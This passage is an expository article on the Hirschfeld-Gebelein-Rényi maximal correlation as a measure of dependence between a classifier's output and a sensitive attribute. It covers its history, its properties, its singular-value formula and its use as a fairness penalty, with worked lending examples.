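# The Hirschfeld-Gebelein-Rényi maximal correlation as a measure of dependence between a classifier's output and a sensitive attribute

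## Demographic parity as statistical independence

The Hirschfeld-Gebelein-Rényi maximal correlation, or HGR, measures how strongly two variables depend on each other. It is the largest ordinary correlation possible between a function of one variable and a function of the other, and it ranges from 0 to 1. Statisticians developed it between 1935 and 1959. In 2019, machine-learning researchers began using it to measure, and to reduce during training, the dependence of a classifier's output on a characteristic such as age, sex or race.

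### A lender's classifier

Suppose a lender has records of past borrowers that include income, debts, address, job, and whether each person repaid. The lender uses them to train a classifier, a program that learns to predict repayment from the other entries. For a new applicant, the classifier outputs a score, such as an estimated 0.83 probability of repayment. The lender turns the score into a decision by approving everyone above a threshold of 0.7 and refusing the rest. The sensitive attribute S is a characteristic on which the decision should not depend. Ŷ denotes the output under study, which can be the score or the decision.

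Demographic parity requires Ŷ to be statistically independent of S. For yes-or-no decisions, this means equal approval rates across groups, which *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) expresses as one equation per group. If the lender approves 60% of men and 45% of women, the demographic parity gap (the largest difference between groups in the rate of favourable decisions) is 0.15. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission uses a looser test for hiring, the four-fifths rule, under which every group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's. The lender would fail this test too, because its approval rate for women is 75% of its rate for men.

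Parity of the score is a stronger condition than parity of the decision. If the score is independent of S, approval rates are equal at every threshold, because the decision depends only on the score. But approval rates that are equal at a threshold of 0.7 can still be very unequal at 0.8.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) restates two objections to demographic parity from earlier work by Dwork and colleagues. First, a lender can satisfy parity by approving creditworthy applicants in one group and unqualified applicants in another, as long as the approval rates match. This can happen without ill will when the lender has few records of the second group. Second, if the groups repay at different rates, parity rules out a classifier that predicts every repayment correctly. The paper proposes equalized odds instead, which a perfect classifier satisfies.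 Equalized odds requires the output to be independent of the sensitive attribute among people with the same true outcome, so applicants who would repay must have the same chance of approval in every group, and so must applicants who would default.

Equalized odds, however, assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct. In *Fairness Constraints*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015) defend equal approval rates when the training labels are past decisions that may be biased, and prefer outcome-based criteria when the true outcomes are known. A lender's records fit neither case exactly, because they show actual repayment but only for people who got a loan.

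The simplest remedy, deleting the sensitive attribute from the inputs, mostly fails because other inputs carry the same information. Grari, Ruf and colleagues (2019) point out in *Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features* that an adult's height is a strong clue to sex. If people of one race live mostly in one district, a classifier that uses addresses can treat them worse even if race is not an input.

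Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, compared classifiers with and without sex as an input. They used 16,281 records from the Adult dataset, which contains US census data for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000. About 30% of the men and 11% of the women do, a gap of 0.19. Logistic regression, a standard classifier that outputs a probability, had a gap of 0.189 in its predictions with sex as an input and 0.184 without it. Naive Bayes, a cruder classifier that treats each input as separate evidence, had gaps of 0.332 and 0.267. Naive Bayes therefore widened the gap in the data considerably, and removing sex reversed less than half of that increase.

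### Independence and correlation

Two variables are independent when knowing one gives no information about the other. In symbols, for every value y of the output and every value s of the attribute,

P(Ŷ = y and S = s) = P(Ŷ = y) × P(S = s).

Independence can also be defined using covariance, as in *Adaptive test of independence based on HSIC measures* (2019). The covariance of A and B is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, E[AB] − E[A]E[B]. Two variables are independent exactly when every bounded continuous function of one has zero covariance with every bounded continuous function of the other.

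The Pearson correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. Dividing removes the units and keeps the result between −1 and 1, and it equals −1 or 1 only when the points lie on a straight line.

Pearson correlation is sometimes enough to detect dependence. Kamishima and colleagues give a toy model of indirect discrimination in which an input X drives both the prediction, Y = X + noise, and the sensitive attribute, S = X + separate noise. The model never uses S, but if X has variance 1 and each noise term has variance 0.25, Y and S have covariance 1 and variance 1.25 each, so their correlation is 1/1.25 = 0.8. Pearson correlation is also enough when the decision is yes or no and the attribute has two values. If a share p of applicants belongs to the first group, the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the difference in approval rates between the groups, so zero correlation is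 equivalent to demographic parity.

With three groups, the Pearson correlation can be zero even when demographic parity fails. Suppose three equally common age groups are coded −1 for young, 0 for middle-aged and 1 for old, and a lender approves only the middle-aged group. The average of S is 0, and the product of S and Ŷ is 0 for every applicant because either the age code or the decision is 0. The covariance is therefore 0 − 0 × 1/3 = 0, and so is the Pearson correlation. Yet the approval rates are 0, 1 and 0, the largest possible gap between groups. S and Ŷ are not independent, because a third of all applicants are both middle-aged and approved, while independence would require 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.

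The correlation misses this because approval rises with age and then falls, and the two halves cancel. Squaring the age code turns it into 1, 0, 1, and the correlation between the squared code and approval is −1. HGR generalises this by searching over all functions of both variables. Real data can also show a dependence on age that changes direction. In the Bank dataset of 41,188 clients, some of whom took out a term deposit, Zafar and colleagues found that an ordinary classifier favoured clients under 25 and over 60.

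### Penalties before 2019

Training a classifier means adjusting its parameters until a loss, a number that grows with its prediction errors, is as small as possible. A penalty is a second term in that sum, so that training minimises

loss + λ × (dependence between Ŷ and S).

With λ = 0 this is ordinary training. As λ grows, the classifier gives up more accuracy in exchange for less dependence. Kamishima and colleagues ran logistic regression on the Adult records with a penalty of this kind and sex as the sensitive attribute:

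| Weight on the penalty | Accuracy | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| none (ordinary logistic regression) | 0.851 | 0.189 |
| 5 | 0.842 | 0.143 |
| 15 | 0.801 | 0.050 |
| 30 | 0.769 | 0.010 |

In the last row, at a weight of 30, the classifier has learned little more than to put everyone in the low-income class. Women make up about a third of the records, so roughly 24% of people in the data have high incomes. Predicting low income for everyone would therefore be right about 76% of the time, with a gap of zero.

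The dependence term in this experiment was mutual information, the sum over all pairs (y, s) of

P(y, s) × ln [ P(y, s) / (P(y) P(s)) ].

Mutual information is zero only under independence, and in the three-age example it is 0.64, which is the entire uncertainty in the decision. It is therefore a sound target, but it is hard to compute. Kamishima and colleagues estimate P(y given s) by averaging the model's probabilities over everyone with attribute value s, which requires a reasonable number of people at each value. They acknowledge that the method does not apply directly to a real-valued attribute or to one with very many values. Training also sometimes got stuck in local minima (parameter settings that no small change improves, though better ones exist elsewhere), and on synthetic data the results became unstable once the weight on the penalty passed 200. Others still use the approach.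 *MIFair*, by Monnier, George and colleagues, extends it to several classes and to combinations of attributes.

Approval rates are hard to optimise in training because they stay constant as the classifier's boundary shifts, then jump when it passes an applicant. Zafar and colleagues therefore replaced the decision with the signed distance from the applicant to the boundary, positive on the approval side, and kept the covariance between that distance and S within a narrow band around zero. They state this as a constraint and note that it can also be a penalty. For linear classifiers the problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

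The covariance between the sensitive attribute and the signed distance from the decision boundary is only a proxy for the difference in approval rates. Suppose one group of four applicants has distances 3, −1, −1, −1 and another has −3, 1, 1, 1. Both groups average zero, so the covariance is zero, but the lender approves one applicant in the first group and three in the second. On the Adult and Bank data, smaller covariance did go with more equal approval rates, but Zafar and colleagues say they observed this relation and did not derive it. For an attribute with more than two ordered values, such as the age code, covariance, like Pearson correlation, can also miss nonlinear dependence.

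*Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms* (Gretton et al., 2005) introduced the third candidate, the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). It uses kernels, which are functions that score how similar two values are. Each kernel corresponds to a possibly infinite list of features of a value, and HSIC is the sum of the squared covariances between every feature of Ŷ and every feature of S. The dependence it detects varies with the kernel. The linear kernel has one feature, the value itself, so in the three-age example HSIC with linear kernels is 0, like the Pearson correlation. If the kernel on age instead has three features, one indicator for each group, the covariances with approval are −1/9, 2/9 and −1/9, and HSIC is 6/81, or about 0.074.

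*Nonparametric Independence Testing for Small Sample Sizes* (2014) explains that with Gaussian or Laplace kernels of any width, HSIC is zero only when the variables are independent. Baharlouei, Beirami and colleagues, who proposed an HGR penalty in *Rényi Fair Inference* (2019), write that HSIC captures only linear dependence, which is true of the linear kernel but not in general. They acknowledge later in the paper that richer kernels can solve the problem, but object to the amount of computation these require.

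Their complaint better fits the first use of HSIC for fairness. *Fair Kernel Learning* (Pérez-Suay, Laparra and colleagues, 2017) added HSIC as a penalty to regression, which gave an exact formula for the solution and allowed several sensitive attributes at once. But the predictions entered the penalty through a linear kernel, so the penalty is zero once the average prediction is the same at every value of S. This requirement, called mean parity, is equivalent to demographic parity for yes-or-no decisions but weaker for scores. *Kernel Dependence Regularizers and Gaussian Processes with Applications to Algorithmic Fairness* (Li, Perez-Suay and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a model that predicts the same average income for men and women but puts only one sex in its top 10% of earners.

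The more lasting objection to HSIC is that its value changes with the choice of kernel, the kernel's settings and the units of the data. Li and colleagues point this out and use a normalised version to reduce the problem. In the three-age example, age determines the decision completely, and HSIC is 0.074. If approvals are recorded as 0 and 100 instead of 0 and 1, HSIC becomes 741. A lender could not tell from either number whether the dependence is weak or total, whereas HGR is 1 in both cases. HSIC is still used, for example in *FairSplit* (2026), a method for fair classification that applies it with a Gaussian kernel to a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers the model uses to represent its inputs.

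### Ages, incomes and cut-offs

Measures based on group rates require someone to divide a continuous attribute, such as age or income, into groups. Zafar and colleagues split the Bank clients into those between 25 and 60 and everyone else. *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) divides the ages in the Adult data, which run from 17 to 80, into six bands, starting with 17–25 and 26–35. Both choices have reasons behind them, but neither follows from the data alone. For example, the six bands put people aged 25 and 26 in different groups but people aged 26 and 35 in the same group.

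The choice of age cut-offs can determine the measured parity gap. Suppose the lender from the three-age example works with exact ages and still approves only the middle third of applicants. With cut-offs at the edges of that third, the parity gap is 1. With a single cut-off at its lower edge, the gap is 0.5, since the lender approves none of the younger group and half of the older one. With a single cut-off at the median age, each half of the population contains half of the approved people, so a regulator comparing "younger" with "older" applicants would find approval rates of 1/3 in both groups and a gap of 0.

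Finer groups help only up to a point, because each group then has fewer people and its approval rate becomes noisy. Zafar and colleagues had this problem with race in the Adult data, where one category made up 0.8% of the records and their method could not equalise its rate with the others.

One response is to choose the groups from the data. In *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables*, Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues (2025) search for the partition in which approval rates differ most, as measured by the sum over groups of each group's share of the population times the squared difference between its approval rate and the overall rate. For the lender with exact ages, searching over partitions into three groups recovers the true boundaries and gives a value of 2/9, while splitting at the median gives 0. The user still has to choose the number of groups.

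HGR can be computed directly on age or income, without dividing people into groups. Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Learning for Continuous Attributes and Treatments*, used it partly because it extends fairness measures to variables such as financial status "without thresholds effects". Shilova and colleagues object that it measures only the overall strength of the dependence. A lender who finds an HGR of 0.4 between age and score knows that the two are related, but not which ages are disadvantaged.

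## 1935 to 1959: the definition and why zero means independence

HGR grew out of the practical problem of how to correlate categories that have no natural numbers. According to *On the prehistory of Correspondence Analysis* (De Leeuw, 1983), Karl Pearson met this problem around 1904 while studying the inheritance of eye colour, hair colour and the coat colours of horses and greyhounds. He had to choose a numerical scale for the colours before he could compute a correlation, and he found that different scales often gave much the same answer. In 1906 he argued that if some arrangement of the categories makes the regression a straight line, that arrangement also gives the largest correlation. De Leeuw notes that this is false in general, and that Pearson had no proof that such an arrangement always exists.

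Hermann Otto Hirschfeld, who later took the name H. O. Hartley, gave the proof in *A Connection between Correlation and Contingency* (1935). He showed how to assign numbers to the rows and columns of any finite table of joint probabilities so that both regressions are straight lines. The average row number within a column is then proportional to the column's number, and the same holds with rows and columns swapped. A table with N rows and Q columns has at most min(N, Q) − 1 useful solutions. At least one of them has a positive correlation, unless every joint probability is the product of its row and column probabilities. Hirschfeld had therefore already linked zero correlation to independence for finite tables. The lender's table of three ages by two decisions has exactly one solution, apart from changes of scale, and it gives the young and the old the same number.

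In 1941 Hans Gebelein treated the problem as finding the largest correlation, extended it to continuous variables, and named the result the maximal correlation. Rényi (1959), in *On Measures of Dependence*, gave it its general form and listed the properties a good measure of dependence should have. He also found conditions under which some pair of functions reaches the maximum.

### The definition

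For an output Ŷ and a sensitive attribute S,

HGR(Ŷ, S) = sup E[f(Ŷ) g(S)],

where f and g range over all functions with

E[f(Ŷ)] = E[g(S)] = 0 and Var[f(Ŷ)] = Var[g(S)] = 1.

The supremum, sup, is the smallest number that no pair of functions exceeds, and is usually the maximum. The two conditions make E[f(Ŷ) g(S)] equal to the Pearson correlation between f(Ŷ) and g(S). They don't limit the correlations we can find, because shifting and rescaling a function to mean zero and variance one doesn't change the size of its correlations. Without the variance condition, multiplying f by 100 would multiply the result by 100. Without the mean condition, the constant functions f = g = 1 would give 1 for every pair of variables, related or not.

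HGR lies between 0 and 1, because no correlation exceeds 1 and replacing f with −f makes any negative correlation positive. If the lender refuses everyone, the decision is constant and no function of it has variance one. Anantharam, Gohari and colleagues (2013), in *On Maximal Correlation, Hypercontractivity, and the Data Processing Inequality*, set HGR to 0 in that case, which matches the demographic parity gap of 0.

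In the three-age example, one pair of functions that reaches the maximum is the squared age code and an indicator of refusal (1 for refused, 0 for approved). Both equal 1 for the young, 0 for the middle-aged and 1 for the old. Their mean is 2/3 and their variance is 2/9, so the standardised values are 0.71, −1.41 and 0.71. The products of the two functions' standardised values are 0.5, 2 and 0.5, which average 1, so HGR = 1.

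### Rényi's seven requirements

Rényi asked that a measure of dependence between two variables should

1. exist for every pair of variables, as long as neither is constant;
2. have the same value when the variables swap places;
3. lie between 0 and 1;
4. equal 0 if and only if the variables are independent;
5. equal 1 if either variable is a function of the other;
6. stay the same under any one-to-one recoding of either variable;
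7. equal the absolute Pearson correlation when the variables are jointly Gaussian (normal).

HGR meets all seven of Rényi's postulates, but Pearson correlation does not. Rényi gives the example of X uniform between −1 and 1 and Y = 5X³ − 3X, where X determines Y completely but their correlation is 0. He also rejects the correlation ratio, which is the standard deviation of the average of Y at each X, divided by the standard deviation of Y. For a point distributed uniformly over a disc, the average height is 0 at every horizontal position, so the correlation ratio is 0, even though the coordinates are dependent because a point at the far right cannot be high up. HGR for the disc is 1/3, which is the correlation between the square of one coordinate and the negative of the square of the other.

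The seven requirements do not single out HGR. Rényi writes that a measure by E. H. Linfoot, √(1 − e^(−2I)), where I is the mutual information, meets them all as well. For yes-or-no decisions this is wrong. The mutual information in the three-age example is 0.64, which gives Linfoot's measure a value of 0.85, although age determines the decision and the fifth requirement demands 1. HGR does give 1 there. Rényi's own judgement was that HGR is superior in many respects but does not make other measures superfluous, and he conceded that it is often difficult to calculate. (An exact formula for variables with finitely many values followed in 1975.)

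### Why zero means independence

Suppose first that Ŷ and S are independent. Then f(Ŷ) and g(S) are independent for any f and g, so the average of their product is the product of their averages, which is 0 × 0. Every correlation in the search is therefore zero, and so is HGR.

For the other direction, let E be any event that depends only on the output, such as "the score is above 0.7", and let F be any event that depends only on the attribute, such as "the applicant is under 25". The indicator of E is the function that equals 1 when E happens and 0 when it does not. It has mean P(E) and variance P(E)(1 − P(E)). Standardise the indicators of E and F, and the average of their product is

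[P(E and F) − P(E)P(F)] / √[P(E)(1 − P(E)) P(F)(1 − P(F))].

The standardised indicators of an output event E and an attribute event F are one particular pair of functions, so the absolute value of their correlation is at most HGR. If HGR is 0, this correlation is also 0, which means P(E and F) = P(E)P(F). An event with probability 0 or 1 has no standardised indicator, but it satisfies the same equation trivially. This holds for every E and F, so the output and the attribute are independent. Rényi's version uses only indicators of the form "the variable is below a", which are enough for numerical variables because the probabilities of such events fix the whole joint distribution.

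### What a small value guarantees

A trained classifier will almost never have an HGR of exactly zero, so the useful question is what a value like 0.1 rules out. The inequality in the proof answers it. Bradley (2016), in *A "Cousin" of a Theorem of Csáki and Fischer*, states it for any pair of events, and dividing by P(F) turns it into a bound on rates:

|P(E | F) − P(E)| ≤ HGR × √[P(E)(1 − P(E))] × √[(1 − P(F)) / P(F)].

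If E is approval and F is membership of a group, the left side is the distance between the group's approval rate and the overall rate. The last factor depends only on the group's size. It is 1 for a group that makes up half the applicants and about 10 for a group that makes up 1%. For a lender who approves half of all applicants and has an HGR of 0.1, the limits are:

| Group's share of applicants | Largest distance from the overall approval rate |
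|---|---|
| 50% | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.15 |
| 2% | 0.35 |
| 1% | 0.497 |

So if the overall approval rate is 50% and HGR is 0.1, a group making up half the population must have an approval rate between 45% and 55%, which most people would find tolerable. A group of 1% could have almost any approval rate. When both the decision and the attribute have two values, HGR is the absolute Pearson correlation and the bound is an equality. For example, a lender who approves half of all applicants but refuses everyone in a 1% group has an HGR of only 0.1005. To keep that group within 5 percentage points of the overall rate, the lender would need an HGR of about 0.01. For a group as small as the 0.8% race category in the Adult data, an HGR of 0.1 is compatible with any approval rate if the overall rate is 50%.

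Conversely, HGR might be large because of some unusual pair of functions even though no group rates differ by much. Bradley gives limits on this that cannot be improved. Let τ be the largest correlation between any event about one variable and any event about the other, so that τ is at most HGR. Rémi Peyre proved that HGR is at most τ(1 − ln τ), and a result by Bradley and Bryc lowers this to τ√(1 − ln τ) if one variable has only two values. If an auditor checked every event about the score against every group and found no correlation above 0.1, HGR would be at most about 0.33, or about 0.18 for a yes-or-no decision. HGR can therefore exceed the largest correlation between events, but only by a modest factor unless that correlation is tiny.

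### Scores, thresholds and sampled labels

A lender may apply HGR to the score or to the decision, and the two values are related. Any function of the decision is also a function of the score, because the score determines the decision. The search over functions of the score therefore includes every candidate in the search over functions of the decision, and

HGR(decision, S) ≤ HGR(score, S)

at every threshold. Sohn, Lin and Song (2026), in *Task-tailored Pre-processing*, state the general rule, which is that applying a function to a variable can only lower HGR or leave it unchanged. They use it to argue that methods which make the training data independent of the sensitive attribute are stricter than necessary when only the model's output has to be independent, and that these methods may give up accuracy for no reason.

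A low HGR for the score therefore guarantees a low HGR for the decisions at every threshold but, as with demographic parity, a low HGR at one threshold does not guarantee a low HGR at the others. For example, suppose groups A and B are equally large. Half the applicants in group A score 0.20 and half score 0.75, while half of those in group B score 0.10 and half score 0.95.

| Output | Approval rate, group A | Approval rate, group B | HGR with the group |
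|---|---|---|---|
| Score | – | – | 1 |
| Decision at threshold 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Decision at threshold 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| Sampled label | 0.475 | 0.525 | 0.05 |

The score has an HGR of 1 because each of the four scores occurs in only one group, so anyone who sees the score knows the group. A threshold of 0.7 removes that information, but a threshold of 0.8 keeps much of it. In the last row, the lender draws the label at random with the score as its probability. The same inequality holds for this label because the draw adds only randomness unrelated to the group. The label's HGR is close to zero even though the score's is 1, so a report of a low HGR means little unless it names the output.

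Grouping the attribute's values, such as sorting ages into bands, can also lower HGR but never raise it. For example, the decisions of the lender who approves the middle third of ages have an HGR of 1 with exact age and 0 with age split at the median.

### The share of variance explained

Fix a function f of the output and ask which g correlates with it best. Write h(s) for the average of f(Ŷ) among people with attribute value s. The average of f(Ŷ) g(S) equals the average of h(S) g(S), and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is at most the standard deviation of h(S). The best g reaches that limit, and it is h itself, rescaled to variance one. Kinjo and Ohkubo (2026), in *Maximal correlation and optimal transformations of probability distributions in tensor-train format*, set out this derivation, and Rényi had the result in 1959:

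HGR² = the largest value of Var(E[f(Ŷ) | S]) over all f with mean 0 and variance 1.

The variance of f(Ŷ), which is 1, is the sum of the variance of its group averages and its average variance within groups, where each group shares one attribute value. HGR² is therefore the largest share of variance that the attribute explains in any function of the output. If the HGR between age and score is 0.4, then age explains at most 16% of the variance of the score, the squared score, an approval decision based only on the score, or any other function of the score.

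A sensitive attribute can explain a small share of the variance in decisions even when the disparity between groups is large. Suppose the lender approves 30% of the young, 60% of the middle-aged and 30% of the old, with the three groups equally common. A middle-aged applicant is then twice as likely to get a loan as anyone else. The overall approval rate is 40%, so the decision has variance 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, while the three group rates have variance 0.02. Age therefore explains 0.02/0.24, or about 8%, of the variance in decisions, and HGR is 0.29.

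When the decision is yes or no, the function g that reaches the maximum gives each group its standardised approval rate, here −0.71, 1.41 and −0.71, with the sign chosen so that higher means more approvals. A lender who computes HGR by finding g therefore also learns which ages are disadvantaged, which partly answers the objection of Shilova and colleagues.

When f and g attain the maximum, the average of f(Ŷ) given S equals HGR × g(S), and the average of g(S) given Ŷ equals HGR × f(Ŷ). Both regressions are therefore straight lines with slope HGR, the property Hirschfeld had looked for in his tables. Rényi proved that a maximising pair exists whenever the chi-squared divergence between the joint distribution and the product of its marginals is finite, which is always true for variables with finitely many values.

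### Jointly Gaussian variables

According to *A Simple Method for Obtaining the Maximal Correlation Coefficient and Related Characterizations* (2012), Gebelein and later H. O. Lancaster proved that HGR equals |ρ|, the absolute Pearson correlation, for jointly Gaussian variables. One way to see this is to scale both variables to mean 0 and variance 1 and write each function as a weighted sum of Hermite polynomials, a sequence that begins x, x² − 1, x³ − 3x. The n-th polynomial of one variable has correlation ρⁿ with the n-th polynomial of the other and no correlation with the rest. With ρ = 0.5, the variables themselves correlate at 0.5, their squares at 0.25 and their third polynomials at 0.125. No weighted sum of the polynomials can give a stronger correlation than the best single pair, which is the variables themselves.

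This gives a familiar scale for reading HGR and a test case for any method that estimates it, because the right answer is known. It also means that a penalty on Pearson correlation would be enough for jointly Gaussian data. But two variables can each be Gaussian without being jointly Gaussian. For example, let X be Gaussian with mean 0, and let Y be X or −X depending on a fair coin toss. Each variable is Gaussian and their correlation is 0, but X² always equals Y², so HGR is 1.

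### Why one does not mean full dependence

Rényi's fifth requirement is that a dependence measure equal 1 if either variable is a function of the other, but it allows the measure to equal 1 in other cases too. HGR can be 1 when neither variable is a function of the other, because it equals 1 whenever some non-constant function of the output equals some function of the attribute. Rényi thought it natural at first sight to exclude such cases, but decided that this would be too restrictive.

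Suppose 0.1% of the lender's applicants are under 18, and the software gives each of them a score of 0. Everyone else gets a positive score that does not depend on age, and 60% of them pass the threshold. Let f be the indicator of "the score is 0" and g the indicator of "the applicant is under 18". Since f and g are equal for every applicant, HGR between score and age is 1, the same value as if the lender had set every score by age alone. The mutual information between score and age is 0.008, and HGR between the approval decision and age is 0.04. HGR between score and age would also be 1 if the applicants under 18 all received a favourable score that no one else received, such as 0.8123.

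Anantharam and colleagues recount a result by Hans Witsenhausen that shows exactly what an HGR of 1 implies. One person sees only the outputs for a batch of applicants, and another sees only the same applicants' attributes. Each must give a yes-or-no answer that does not become nearly certain in advance. As the batches grow, the two can make their chance of agreeing approach 100% if and only if HGR is 1. In the example, both can answer the question "is anyone in this batch under 18?" With 700 applicants, the answer is yes about half the time, and the two always agree. If HGR is below 1, larger batches do not help, because a whole batch of independent applicants has the same HGR as a single applicant.

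Arató, Katona and colleagues (2021), in *Rényi 100, Quantitative and Qualitative (In)dependence*, treat this sensitivity to tiny groups as a serious flaw. As the share of applicants under 18 shrinks from 0.1% towards nothing, the joint distribution of score and age approaches independence, where HGR is 0, yet HGR stays at 1. A negligible change in the data can therefore move the measure from one end of its range to the other. They also show that the sixth requirement causes this problem, because no measure can be continuous if it is zero only under independence and stays the same under every one-to-one recoding. They would require only that shifts, rotations and changes of unit leave the measure unchanged, and they recommend distance correlation, which compares the distances between people on one variable with their distances on the other. A lender faces a trade-off, because invariance under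 recoding also means that HGR does not depend on units or on how anyone numbers the categories of race. The lack of continuity causes the most trouble in estimation. If no two people in a sample share the same score or the same age, each person is a group of one, and the largest correlation over all functions is exactly 1 whatever the true dependence.

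## 1975: an exact formula for variables with finitely many values

The definition of HGR calls for a search over all functions of the output and all functions of the attribute, but gives no method for it. When both variables have finitely many values, the search is unnecessary because HGR is one of the singular values of a matrix built from the joint probabilities. Hans Witsenhausen showed this in 1975, in the same paper as his result about two observers trying to agree. The underlying decomposition is older. *Universal Features for High-Dimensional Learning and Inference* (Huang, Makur and colleagues, 2024) traces it to Hirschfeld, and notes that Gebelein's and Rényi's line of work used equivalent eigenvalues because few people used singular values at the time. Fairness researchers usually credit Witsenhausen.

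### The matrix Q

Write the joint probabilities as a table, with a row for each output y and a column for each attribute value s. Then divide every entry by the square root of its row total times its column total:

Q(y, s) = P(y, s) / √(P(y) P(s)).

A matrix turns one list of numbers into another, and its singular values describe how much it can stretch a list. Each entry of the new list comes from multiplying a row of the matrix by the old list, entry by entry, and adding the products. The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The first singular value is the length of the longest result the matrix can produce from a list of length 1. The second is the length of the longest result from a list of length 1 that is perpendicular to the list that gave the first, meaning that the products of their corresponding entries sum to zero. Each later singular value is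 defined the same way, using lists perpendicular to all the earlier ones. A matrix with two rows and three columns has two singular values.

The first singular value is also the largest value of Σ a(y) Q(y, s) b(s) over vectors a and b of length 1. The second is the largest value when a must also be perpendicular to the a that gave the first, and b to the b that gave the first.

Viswanath and Clifford (2017), in *Nonlinear Canonical Component Analysis*, prove the theorem by rewriting the correlation in this form. Let a(y) = √P(y) × f(y) and b(s) = √P(s) × g(s). Then

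E[f(Ŷ) g(S)] = Σ P(y, s) f(y) g(s) = Σ a(y) Q(y, s) b(s).

Since f has mean 0 and variance 1, the average of f² is 1, so the list a has length 1. The mean of f is Σ √P(y) a(y), and since this is 0, the list a is perpendicular to the list of square roots √P(y). In the same way, the conditions on g mean that b has length 1 and is perpendicular to the list of square roots √P(s).

Without the mean condition, the constant functions f = g = 1 give 1, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality no other pair gives more. The first singular value of Q is therefore 1 for every pair of variables, related or not, and the lists that produce it are √P(y) and √P(s). The mean condition excludes exactly this pair. The largest value left is the second singular value, so

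HGR(Ŷ, S) = σ₂(Q).

Dividing the entries of the second pair of singular vectors by √P(y) and √P(s) gives the functions f and g that maximize the correlation. *Tensorizing maximal correlations* (2010) uses a variant that subtracts P(y)P(s) from each joint probability before dividing by √(P(y)P(s)). This removes the uninformative singular value of 1, so HGR becomes the largest singular value.

### Three groups and two decisions

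Suppose a lender's applicants fall into three groups that make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the total and have approval rates of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. The overall approval rate is 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.06 = 0.51.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Approval rate | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| P(approved and in group) | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| P(refused and in group) | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
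| Q, approved | 0.594 | 0.383 | 0.188 |
| Q, refused | 0.404 | 0.391 | 0.447 |

For example, the top left entry of Q is 0.30 / √(0.51 × 0.5) = 0.594. The square roots of the group shares are 0.707, 0.548 and 0.447. Multiplying Q by the vector of these square roots gives 0.714 and 0.700, the square roots of 0.51 and 0.49. The resulting vector has length 1, as the theorem requires.

The only other direction that matters is the list 0.560, −0.048, −0.827, which also has length 1 and is perpendicular to the first. Multiplying Q by this list gives 0.159 and −0.162, and the length of that result is the HGR, 0.227. Dividing each entry of the list by the square root of its group's share gives g, the standardised approval rate, which is 0.79 for group A, −0.09 for group B and −1.85 for group C.

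The functions f and g also make it possible to recover the whole table. Kinjo and Ohkubo give the general expansion, in which f₂, g₂ are the pair that reaches HGR and the later pairs belong to the later singular values:

P(y, s) = P(y) P(s) × [1 + σ₂ f₂(y) g₂(s) + σ₃ f₃(y) g₃(s) + …].

With two decisions, there is only one term after the 1. For approval, f is 0.98, so the probability of being approved and in group A is 0.51 × 0.5 × (1 + 0.227 × 0.98 × 0.79) = 0.30.

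### The chi-squared divergence

The chi-squared divergence χ² adds up the squared differences between the actual joint probabilities and those that independence would give, each divided by the latter:

χ² = Σ (P(y, s) − P(y)P(s))² / (P(y)P(s)).

Expanding the square gives Σ Q(y, s)² − 2 + 1, so χ² is the sum of the squared entries of Q, minus 1. That sum is also the sum of the squared singular values. The reason is that rotations do not change the sum of squared entries, and two suitable rotations turn any matrix into one with its singular values on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Since the first singular value is 1,

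χ² = σ₂² + σ₃² + σ₄² + …

The first term is HGR², and the others cannot be negative, so HGR² ≤ χ². In the lender's table the squared entries of Q sum to 1.052, which gives χ² = 0.052 and HGR = √χ² ≈ 0.227 without searching for a direction.

This shortcut works whenever either variable has only two values, because Q then has only two singular values, 1 and σ₂. Asoodeh, Alajaji and Linder (2015), in *On Maximal Correlation, Mutual Information and Data Privacy*, derive the equality from the product of Q and its transpose, a two-by-two matrix with eigenvalues 1 and HGR². Baharlouei and colleagues state the two-valued case as a least-squares problem. For the lender, the problem is to predict the decision from the group with the smallest mean squared error, which is 0.237. The decision's total variance is 0.2499, so HGR² is the share of variance the prediction removes, 1 − 0.237/0.2499 = 0.052.

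With three or more values on both sides, χ² can exceed HGR². Suppose the lender has three outcomes (refusal, a small loan and a large loan) and gives each of three groups its own outcome. Every diagonal entry of Q is 1 and every other entry is 0, whatever the group sizes. All three singular values are 1, so HGR = 1 and χ² = 2. If the lender instead refuses everyone in one of three equally large groups and tosses a coin between a small and a large loan for everyone else, the singular values are 1, 1 and 0. HGR is still 1, but χ² falls to 1. HGR measures only the strongest link between outcome and group, while χ² adds up the squares of all the links. If the variable with fewer values has K values, this sum has at most K − 1 terms, each no larger than HGR², so χ² is at most (K − 1) × HGR².

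A batch of independent applicants has the same HGR as a single applicant, but χ² grows with each one added. Anantharam and colleagues reproduce a short proof that the singular values for two independent applicants together are all the products of one singular value from each applicant's matrix. The largest product is 1 × 1 and the next largest is 1 × HGR, so HGR stays the same. Each of the lender's applicants multiplies 1 + χ² by 1.0516, so for 100 applicants χ² is 1.0516¹⁰⁰ − 1, or about 152, while HGR is still 0.227.

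When dependence is weak, χ² is also about twice the mutual information, and *A Maximal Correlation Approach to Imposing Fairness in Machine Learning* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2020) uses this approximation in its method. In the lender's table, mutual information is 0.0263 and half of χ² is 0.0258. Penalizing either therefore has nearly the same effect once a classifier is close to parity. The chi-squared penalty of 2019 works because HGR² ≤ χ², and later methods penalized the singular values themselves during training.

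### From HGR to the gap in approval rates

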